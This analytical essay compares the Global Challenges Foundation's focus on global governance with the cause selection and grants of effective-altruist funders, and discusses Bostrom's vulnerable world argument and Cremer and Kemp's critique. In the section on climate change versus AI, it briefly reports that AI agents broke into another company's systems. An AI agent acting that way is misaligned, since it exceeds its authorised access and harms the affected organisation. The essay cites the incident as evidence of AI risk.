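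The two funders also support many of the same groups. SecureBio, which works on detecting and preventing engineered pandemics, has received grants of US$4 million and US$3.43 million from Open Philanthropy, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended another US$754,000 in 2025. This overlap makes the larger funder hard to replace if it leaves. Open Philanthropy gave FABRIC, which runs educational camps for teenagers, an "exit grant" of US$582,000 to cover about a year. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended US$85,000 for FABRIC, mostly as a matching pledge.

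*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* calls a dominant funder "a single point of failure" and cites the FTX collapse as a warning. It also argues that people in separate organisations are more likely to diversify well than the same people in one office. That seems right, though two organisations with the same donor could still lose their funding at the same time.

Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes may also rise and fall together. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both depend heavily on AI. He asked people who know the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One answered that the AI model Claude had estimated 10 percent and that their own guess would have been higher, if anything.

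Much of the expected growth depends on the same companies. Berger predicts that AI wealth will add roughly US$40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but Stan points out that this forecast assumed both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. Anthropic has since done so. If the forecast is right, new donors could reduce the field's dependence on two families but increase its dependence on AI companies, whose products many grantees study or criticise.

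The foundation relies just as heavily on a single donor, though Szombatfalvy's fortune was mostly in property, a different part of the economy.

### Technical research and policy

Effective-altruist funders spend a lot on policy as well as on the technical research they are known for funding. Among the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recipients, those working mainly on policy, governance and law received about US$11 million, and those working mainly on technical AI research received about US$7 million. Most of the rest went to biosecurity, forecasting, journalism, training and shared services.

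The split is rough because many groups do both. The AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts of how AI may develop, got US$2 million. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute used to concentrate on mathematics and now mostly campaigns. Counting these two groups as policy would raise the policy share from about a third of the round to more than two-fifths.

The AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI, was one of the largest policy recipients, at US$1.6 million. Its surveys resemble the foundation's but cover one technology in one country. RAND's centre for technology and security policy got US$1 million, and the Centre for the Governance of AI got US$756,000. These groups mainly try to influence national governments and AI companies.

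Much less went to work on global institutions, the foundation's main interest. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva, which works with diplomats and UN bodies, received US$400,000. The Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers that has called for UN action on advanced AI, received US$15,950. The two grants made up little more than 1 percent of the round.

Coefficient Giving's letter has no comparable total for AI policy. Its *Navigating Transformative AI* fund, which covers both governance and research, has made over 570 grants. Open Philanthropy's policy grants included US$3 million over two years to the Center for Responsible Innovation, which promotes AI as a political issue and develops policy.

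Its biosecurity grants are just as varied. The grants listed in Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* include US$4.6 million for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which advises American politicians, and US$754,525 for a University of Pretoria study of far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that can kill airborne germs. Open Philanthropy's *Scientific Innovation Tools and Techniques* also lists a grant to Global Shield, a group that lobbies governments on all the major catastrophic risks together. The foundation's early risk reports tried to do something similar.

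The nearest match to the foundation in size and subject is a much smaller fund at Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away. According to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*, its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund made ten grants totalling US$1.67 million in 2025. It put US$250,000 into talks between American, Russian and Chinese experts on nuclear weapons, and US$400,000 into research on how to stop a nuclear war after it has begun. Most of its other grants also supported unofficial diplomacy, training or policy work.

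About two-fifths of that money went to nuclear risks, a far higher share than at the larger effective-altruist funders. The fund took in US$8.25 million during the year, nearly five times what it granted, and held US$7.5 million in December. So it either had trouble spending its money quickly or was saving it for a crisis, as the report partly suggests.

The foundation paid for specific products: risk reports, surveys, designs for global institutions and research overviews. By contrast, nearly every entry on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list is for "general support", which pays for an organisation's staff and rent and lets it choose its own projects.

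Berger's letter gives an example of what this can achieve when it works. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave US$250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. It began with five fellows and now trains around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and the programme reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in the field. Outsiders can at least check the number of people trained, but the case is weak evidence of how an average grant turns out, since Berger picked it as a success and discloses that his wife now works at MATS.

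### Five overviews at €10,000 each

The foundation's research grants were on a very different scale. It paid €10,000, about US$11,000, for each of five research overviews on catastrophic risks or their governance:

- One was the 2019 governance map, *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, which covered eight hazards and two underlying drivers.
- Another assessed international rules on weapons of mass destruction and argued that the standards had weakened while the threat became more complex.
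- The Council on Strategic Risks, an American security think tank, proposed a "Responsibility to Prepare and Prevent" for the security effects of climate change.
- A paper on complexity asked why existing institutions struggle with risks that have many interacting causes.
- A systematic review examined how natural disasters and political violence affect each other.

A €10,000 grant pays for perhaps two months of a researcher's time, enough to review existing work and suggest ideas but not to run experiments or collect much new data. Some of the overviews were good value for that price. The governance study suggested "tail risk treaties", under which countries would agree in advance to step up action quickly if early warning signs of catastrophic change appeared. This is close to the rule that worked for asteroid 2024 YR4, and to what the foundation called for on the Atlantic currents in its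 2026 report.

The Council on Strategic Risks found that governments had no standard source of climate security information, that the people who understood the danger rarely spoke to security officials, and that climate policy and security policy ran on different timetables. It proposed regular assessments, senior security figures to present them to decision-makers, and a way to coordinate the two kinds of policy.

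Someone who posted the five overviews on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, said they didn't hear much about the foundation. The only writers they recognised from work on catastrophic risks were Luke Kemp and Catherine Rhodes of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who wrote the governance overview.

The post expressed hope that good research was coming from people outside effective-altruist funding networks. It didn't judge the quality of the overviews, but asked readers what they thought of them. One person's unfamiliarity with the researchers is weak evidence, because an expert on disarmament or civil war may have a long record that AI safety researchers have never come across. But it suggests that by then the foundation and the movement knew little of each other's researchers, only a few years after they had written reports together.

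### Recipients they have in common

The Council on Strategic Risks is the clearest example of a group that has received money from both the Global Challenges Foundation and effective-altruist funders. Open Philanthropy gave it US$6.53 million for biosecurity fellowships, policy work and general operations, almost 600 times what the foundation paid for the climate paper.

The other connections are looser:

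- **Centre for the Study of Existential Risk:** the foundation paid for Kemp and Rhodes's overview, and Tallinn is one of the centre's co-founders.
- **Centre for Effective Altruism:** it was a partner in the project behind the foundation's 2016 risk report. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended US$117,000 for it in 2025.
- **Macrostrategy Research Initiative:** Nick Bostrom, who started the foundation's collaboration with Oxford, now works there. The fund recommended US$60,000 for it in the same round.
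- **Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers:** the foundation now shares this fund with Founders Pledge and with Longview Philanthropy, which had early support from Coefficient Giving.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who co-wrote the 2016 report, now directs far more money than the foundation ever had. He joined Open Philanthropy in 2019 and runs Coefficient Giving's biosecurity programme. Its current plans include better protective masks, buildings that limit the spread of germs, early detection of unknown pathogens and faster development of medical treatments.

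## Why the two kinds of funder chose differently

Szombatfalvy started from the view that the world lacks institutions able to manage its gravest risks, whereas effective-altruist funders chose their causes using a method for comparing problems. An Open Philanthropy paper draws a general contrast between following commitments a founder made in advance, as many foundations do, and choosing problems by how much good each dollar does.

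The foundation has changed its list of risks several times but kept the same diagnosis. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation in the effective altruism movement, changed its causes while keeping its method of looking for problems that were big, solvable and neglected. Its co-founder Todd recounts in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* how this method led it from global health to pandemics and AI.

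### One weakness behind many risks

Staff at the Global Challenges Foundation write in the conclusion of its 2026 risk report that "the underlying dynamics are the same" across most of the dangers it covers: ineffective governance, weak accountability and too little coordination between countries. Governments have separate agencies for forests, oceans and emissions, although problems in one area spread to the others. The staff think donors, including philanthropists, often make this division worse by funding each problem separately.

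If they are right, better collective decisions would reduce several dangers at once. Such decisions might also help with dangers nobody has noticed yet, which a grant for one known hazard can't do.

In the foreword to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* (2026), Jens Orback warns that it is tempting to seek "purely technical solutions" or to out-arm one's neighbour. His example is the arms race in autonomous weapons. He doesn't mention funders of AI safety research, though the warning could sound like a rebuke to them. He writes that he likes rules because they protected him as the smallest child in the classroom, and he wants rules that protect weaker countries in the same way.

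*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* gives this view some support. It finds that treaties cover climate change and nuclear weapons but usually lack clear means of enforcement, while there are few or no rules for catastrophic uses of AI and solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight). No central body covers all the risks.

Weak cooperation doesn't cause every danger. Asteroids would exist under any government, and one small group could release an engineered virus even in a well-governed world. Where weak cooperation does contribute to several dangers, it may be the hardest thing to change, and a funder may do more good by working on particular dangers directly.

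### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* sets out the three criteria that effective-altruist funders use:

- **Importance:** how many individuals a problem affects, how badly, and how much good a breakthrough would do.
- **Neglectedness:** how little money and attention the problem already gets. Cancer kills about eight times as many people as tuberculosis but gets about 100 times as much research money, or roughly 12 times as much per death.
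- **Tractability:** how much progress more money can be expected to buy.

The criteria fit together in a simple formula. Let I be the value of solving the whole problem, R the money people already spend on it, and T the share of the problem that doubling R would solve. If progress is steady over that range, then:

value of an extra dollar ≈ I × T / R

If two problems are equally important and tractable, but one gets US$1 billion a year and the other US$10 million, an extra dollar does 100 times as much good on the second.

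In 2014, Berger applied these criteria to catastrophic risks for Open Philanthropy in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*. The risks did well on importance and neglectedness but badly on tractability, because humanity has little experience of such disasters and a donor could hardly tell whether a grant had made one less likely. Berger decided that the strengths outweighed the weakness.

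He thought American donors were spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on climate change and tens of millions on nuclear security. He knew of no other catastrophic risk that got more than single-digit millions. His leading candidates were therefore biosecurity, geoengineering and AI, in that order. His colleague Holden Karnofsky rated AI considerably higher.

Open Philanthropy had not ruled out the foundation's approach. In its February 2014 overview of the field, it named the Global Challenges Foundation among seven organisations that worked on catastrophic risks in general. It had no strong view on whether such work was better than tackling one risk at a time. A year later, it was still open to projects that cut across risks, including work on better general ways to govern new technologies.

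80,000 Hours was more positive about the idea. Its *Improving incentives and governance for global public goods* describes fixing global governance as "extremely difficult but high impact if it succeeds", and finds surprisingly little such work aimed at catastrophic risks. Its example is the Biological Weapons Convention, which gives states some reason not to develop such weapons but is underfunded and weakly enforced.

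*Global governance*, an entry in an effective altruism reference work, records that 80,000 Hours once rated the subject a "potential highest priority area". 80,000 Hours now includes it in a broader problem that it "sometimes" recommends, because it knows of fewer good opportunities there than on its top problems. Effective altruists thus largely accepted that weak governance was a serious problem but were less sure what to fund.

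Coefficient Giving has since begun to give more weight to importance and less to tractability, because progress sometimes becomes possible on causes that looked hopeless. For example, it was an early supporter of campaigners for more housing, who later won major changes in New York and California. By that reasoning, UN reform should look more attractive than it did ten years ago. But housing campaigners can win in one city and move on to the next, whereas any one of five governments can block a change to the UN Charter.

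### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a donor can support either a campaign to reform global institutions or a narrow safety measure, such as a rule for laboratories. The figures below are made up to show how the comparison works.

expected benefit per dollar = (chance of success × risk removed) / cost

| | Broad reform | Narrow measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | US$100 million | US$10 million |
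| Chance that the money brings success | 0.1% | 20% |
| Cut in the chance of a catastrophe this century, if it succeeds | 2 percentage points | 0.01 percentage points |
| Expected cut | 0.002 points | 0.002 points |
| Expected cut per US$10 million | 0.0002 points | 0.002 points |

The narrow measure does ten times as much good per dollar, although a successful reform would remove 200 times as much risk.

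A tenfold change in any of the three inputs changes the result tenfold, so the comparison depends most on the one that is hardest to estimate, the reform's chance of success. A donor can estimate a campaign's cost fairly well, and a reform can't remove more risk than there is. But the chance of success could be 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, and nobody has good evidence for either. At 1 in 100, the two projects are equally good. At 1 in 20, the reform is five times better, and at 1 in 100,000, it is 1,000 times worse.

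The value of a donation to a reform campaign depends on how much it raises the chance of reform. If governments would have agreed to the reform anyway, the campaign achieved nothing, however good the reform is.

The foundation gives no such estimate. Its staff admit that change on this scale is "hard, slow and rarely linear", but they point out that progress often comes in unexpected places. Partial success could matter a lot. Suppose the reform campaign also had a 10 percent chance of producing a smaller agreement that cut the risk by 0.1 points. Its expected benefit would rise sixfold, to 0.0012 points per US$10 million, mostly because of the smaller agreement. The best argument for the foundation's work may therefore be the partial successes its campaigns could produce.

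### Which disasters count, and for whom

In *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, Beckstead (2015) explains why Open Philanthropy, unlike some effective altruists who focus on the distant future, didn't treat extinction as the only disaster that matters. He separates "level 1" events, which kill hundreds of millions of people, from "level 2" events, which kill everyone. He thinks every danger he knows of, except AI, is much more likely to cause a level 1 event than a level 2 event.

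Such an event could still ruin the long-term future. Historians don't agree on what caused the scientific and social progress of the last few centuries. The world wars and the 1918 influenza each killed no more than about 5 percent of humanity, so they are weak evidence about whether progress would survive something much worse. Beckstead compares humanity to a sapling in the care of someone who barely knows how saplings grow. That person can't be sure it will still become a great tree after losing 40 percent of its branches.

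Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a level 1 event has a 5 percent chance of happening and that humanity would then have a 1 in 100 chance of never recovering. That adds 0.05 percentage points to the risk of a permanent catastrophe, as much as a direct extinction risk of 1 in 2,000. The foundation's 2015 report used the same reasoning. The two kinds of funder therefore disagree much less about nuclear war or pandemics than the word "extinction" suggests. AI is the main exception, because a system able to kill hundreds of millions of people might be able to kill everyone.

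They also differ in how they argue about future people. *The Moral Value of the Far Future* (Karnofsky 2014) describes an idea popular among effective altruists, that most of the people anyone can help have not been born yet. If those lives count fully, preventing extinction becomes enormously important. The foundation speaks up for future generations too, and one of its partners wants a UN commissioner to represent them, but the foundation says more about fairness between people alive now. Poor countries often suffer most from warming they did little to cause, and they have little influence over the response.

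The foundation's staff defend fairness partly on the practical ground that countries with no say in the rules have less reason to trust them. An effective altruist could accept this as a claim about tractability without agreeing that fairness matters for its own sake.

The case for working on AI doesn't depend on future generations either. 80,000 Hours' *Our list of the most pressing world problems* considers a reader who ignores future generations and animals but expects AI to transform the world as early as 2030. It concludes that AI and biological risks would plausibly still come first for that reader, because they threaten people alive today. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* uses ordinary cost-benefit analysis to argue that the United States should spend more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters that could kill at least five billion people. Someone's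 expectations about AI in the next few years may therefore matter more than their view of the distant future.

### Climate change or AI

80,000 Hours ranks loss of control over AI first on its main list and climate change last. It still considers climate change a large problem and expects it to cause many millions of avoidable deaths. By its figures, preventing engineered pandemics gets US$1–2 billion a year, about a five-hundredth of what climate change gets. An extra dollar would therefore do as much good on climate change only if importance times tractability were about 500 times as high as for pandemics. It also estimates that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide work on reducing AI risks.

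The comparison is less helpful for judging the foundation's climate work. Most climate money doesn't pay for better treaties, so a project on climate governance could be neglected even though the field as a whole is crowded. Berger made a similar distinction in 2014, when he passed over most climate work but favoured research on geoengineering, which received only about US$10 million a year worldwide. Coefficient Giving still says it can find good opportunities in crowded areas.

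The case for funding work on AI risk has become much stronger since then. In 2014 Berger reported that most academic AI researchers didn't see powerful autonomous systems as a substantial risk. By 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. That is far from a catastrophe, but some of the behaviour people worried about has now happened.

### Universal institutions or targeted policy

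The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Governance* defines global governance broadly enough to include a treaty on one kind of weapon as well as a new UN Charter, and the foundation supports campaigns for both.

Researchers and funders close to effective altruism also work on international rules, but they tend to pick narrow ones. A report on the website of Bostrom's old institute, Future of Humanity Institute (2017), recommends developing rules for geoengineering research because the lack of agreed standards may be holding back safe experiments. Founders Pledge highlights a free tool that screens orders for synthetic DNA, so that companies don't unknowingly help someone build a dangerous virus. Founders Pledge also says its catastrophic risks fund is "building up international capacity for cooperation", an aim similar to the foundation's.

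The DNA tool shows how the two approaches differ. It reduces the risk as soon as some companies adopt it, without any vote at the UN, but a determined buyer can go to a company that doesn't screen. A targeted funder would try to persuade one government after another to make screening compulsory. A reformer would reply that a few governments will always hold out, and that only a binding worldwide rule can stop buyers from using companies in those countries. Both could be right, because voluntary screening is the quickest way to start, but the last holdouts are the hardest to reach.

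### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Some thinkers who shaped effective altruism want global institutions as ambitious as those the foundation wants. Toby Ord, one of the philosophers thanked in the 2015 report, compares building institutions to protect humanity with writing a constitution for the whole species. The Alternative Global's *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war* quotes the passage and objects that trust has to grow from local communities, not from political elites.

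Nick Bostrom gives the most developed argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He asks what would happen if technology reached a point where civilisation would almost certainly suffer devastation unless the world changed how it governed itself. According to *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of the paper, he defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade.

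Robin Hanson's response, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, quotes Bostrom's main example, in which a physicist in the 1930s discovers how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might then have tried to ban nuclear physics, or to remove all glass, metal or sources of electricity. Real nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but this was lucky, since nobody knew it before the physics was done.

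The argument runs as follows:

1. People may one day invent something that makes mass destruction very easy, or that gives states a strong reason to strike first or to go on doing damage that adds up.
2. Governments can't reliably stop every individual or small group in their territory from using it.
3. States have no reliable way to solve their most serious problems of cooperation.
4. Among billions of people, at least a few would use it to destroy.
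5. To be safe from every such invention, the world would need much stronger preventive policing and much stronger global governance.

Policing deals mainly with dangerous individuals, while global governance deals mainly with dangerous states. Szombatfalvy reached a similar conclusion about states by considering climate change and nuclear weapons, without imagining any new technology.

But Bostrom doesn't require the new order to be fair. He accepts a world government, one dominant power or very robust cooperation between states. The foundation wants a system that is effective but also legitimate and just, so rule by a single great power wouldn't qualify. Bostrom also discusses constant worldwide surveillance, with everyone wearing a "freedom tag" fitted with cameras and microphones.

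Bostrom's argument depends on such an invention existing, which he doesn't prove. A body strong enough to control one would also create a danger of its own. In the hypothetical example above, a successful reform cut the risk of a catastrophe by two percentage points. If the new body had a 2% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, and that would be as bad as the catastrophe, the reform would have no net benefit.

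Bostrom's argument implies that global governance is more important, but it doesn't show that governance is any easier to improve. This may be why funders who take him seriously still pay mostly for narrower work.

### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

The sharpest criticism of this way of thinking came from two researchers inside the field: Carla Zoe Cremer, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, who worked at a similar centre in Cambridge and had co-written the governance map that the foundation paid for. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they attack what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which values the future mainly for the enormous number of happy, technologically enhanced beings it could contain.

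They argue that few people share those values. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the view that only results make an action right or wrong. Yet by Bostrom's definition, humanity living fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war.

They also object to ranking hazards one by one, because the damage depends on how exposed and vulnerable people are and how they respond. Solar geoengineering, for example, might look fairly safe by itself, but temperatures would rise rapidly if a war or an eruption stopped it for a long time. This argument supports the foundation's emphasis on connected risks, although its reports give most hazards a separate chapter.

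Their third target is expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. They cite a calculation in which Bostrom assumes a 1 percent chance that 10^54 people will one day live. He then considers cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point:

0.01 × 10^54 × 10^−20 = 10^32 expected lives

A change far too small to measure thus outweighs saving everyone alive. Scholars in the field told Cremer and Kemp that the danger from AI is likely enough to justify action without relying on such tiny probabilities. That is a good answer for AI, but Cremer and Kemp reply that it gives no rule for other unlikely dangers. Szombatfalvy's rule for nearly infinite losses has the same problem.

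Cremer and Kemp worry most about remedies that make things worse. Governments have often used emergencies to take powers they later kept, and the threat of human extinction would be the strongest excuse for doing so. Some readers of Bostrom's draft thought the freedom tags were a deliberately extreme thought experiment. Cremer and Kemp answer that he published the paper in a policy journal, listed worldwide surveillance among its policy implications, and promoted the idea in a TED talk with over 2.5 million views.

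Cremer and Kemp would rather ban or delay dangerous technologies. They point to the 1976 treaty against using weather modification in war, which seems to have curtailed research, in reply to critics who often say that nobody can stop a useful technology. They also want citizens' assemblies to judge which risks are worth taking, citing mathematical work suggesting that a diverse group can solve problems better than a more uniform group of more capable people.

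Their argument is strongest on values and power, and weaker on AI. They complained in 2021 that researchers were speculating about systems nobody had built. Researchers can now study far more capable systems directly, though it is still uncertain whether such systems could cause extinction. The charge that the field cares only about distant generations also doesn't fit Beckstead's essay well. Cost-benefit analysis can be used to defend spending to prevent catastrophes to voters who care mainly about themselves and their children.

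The criticism, too, favours the foundation only in part. Its work on citizens' assemblies is close to what Cremer and Kemp recommend, but Szombatfalvy's neutral force with authority over every state is the kind of concentrated power they fear. It is also no more democratic for a wealthy Swedish investor to decide what global institutions need than for a wealthy American to decide which technologies to make safe. Cremer and Kemp add in the published version, *Democratising Risk* (2024), that the approach suits elites who themselves contribute to the risks.

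Social circles may explain part of the split. Cremer and Kemp observe that the main research centres cluster in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, that technology billionaires fund much of the field, and that its ideas resemble those of Silicon Valley. No comparable source explains the foundation's choices by its nationality. People from a small country that is not a great power may trust international rules more, but that is only an inference. Szombatfalvy's own book offers a better-documented explanation.

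### Whether the gap narrowed in 2025 and 2026

The two kinds of funder have moved closer on war and diplomacy. They now share a nuclear fund, and the foundation's latest risk report covers AI, but only its use in war. The foundation could easily have paid for the unofficial talks between great powers that Founders Pledge supports.

The foundation and 80,000 Hours have moved further apart on civilian AI. The foundation still does little in this area, while 80,000 Hours decided in April 2025 to concentrate on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. 80,000 Hours no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to advanced AI, so its views on climate change will gradually go out of date.

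International rules for AI developers would be an obvious subject for both kinds of funder, because such rules would require the technical knowledge that effective-altruist funders have paid for and the treaty experience of the foundation's partners. For now, 80,000 Hours refers readers who want other rankings to the foundation's list of global risks.
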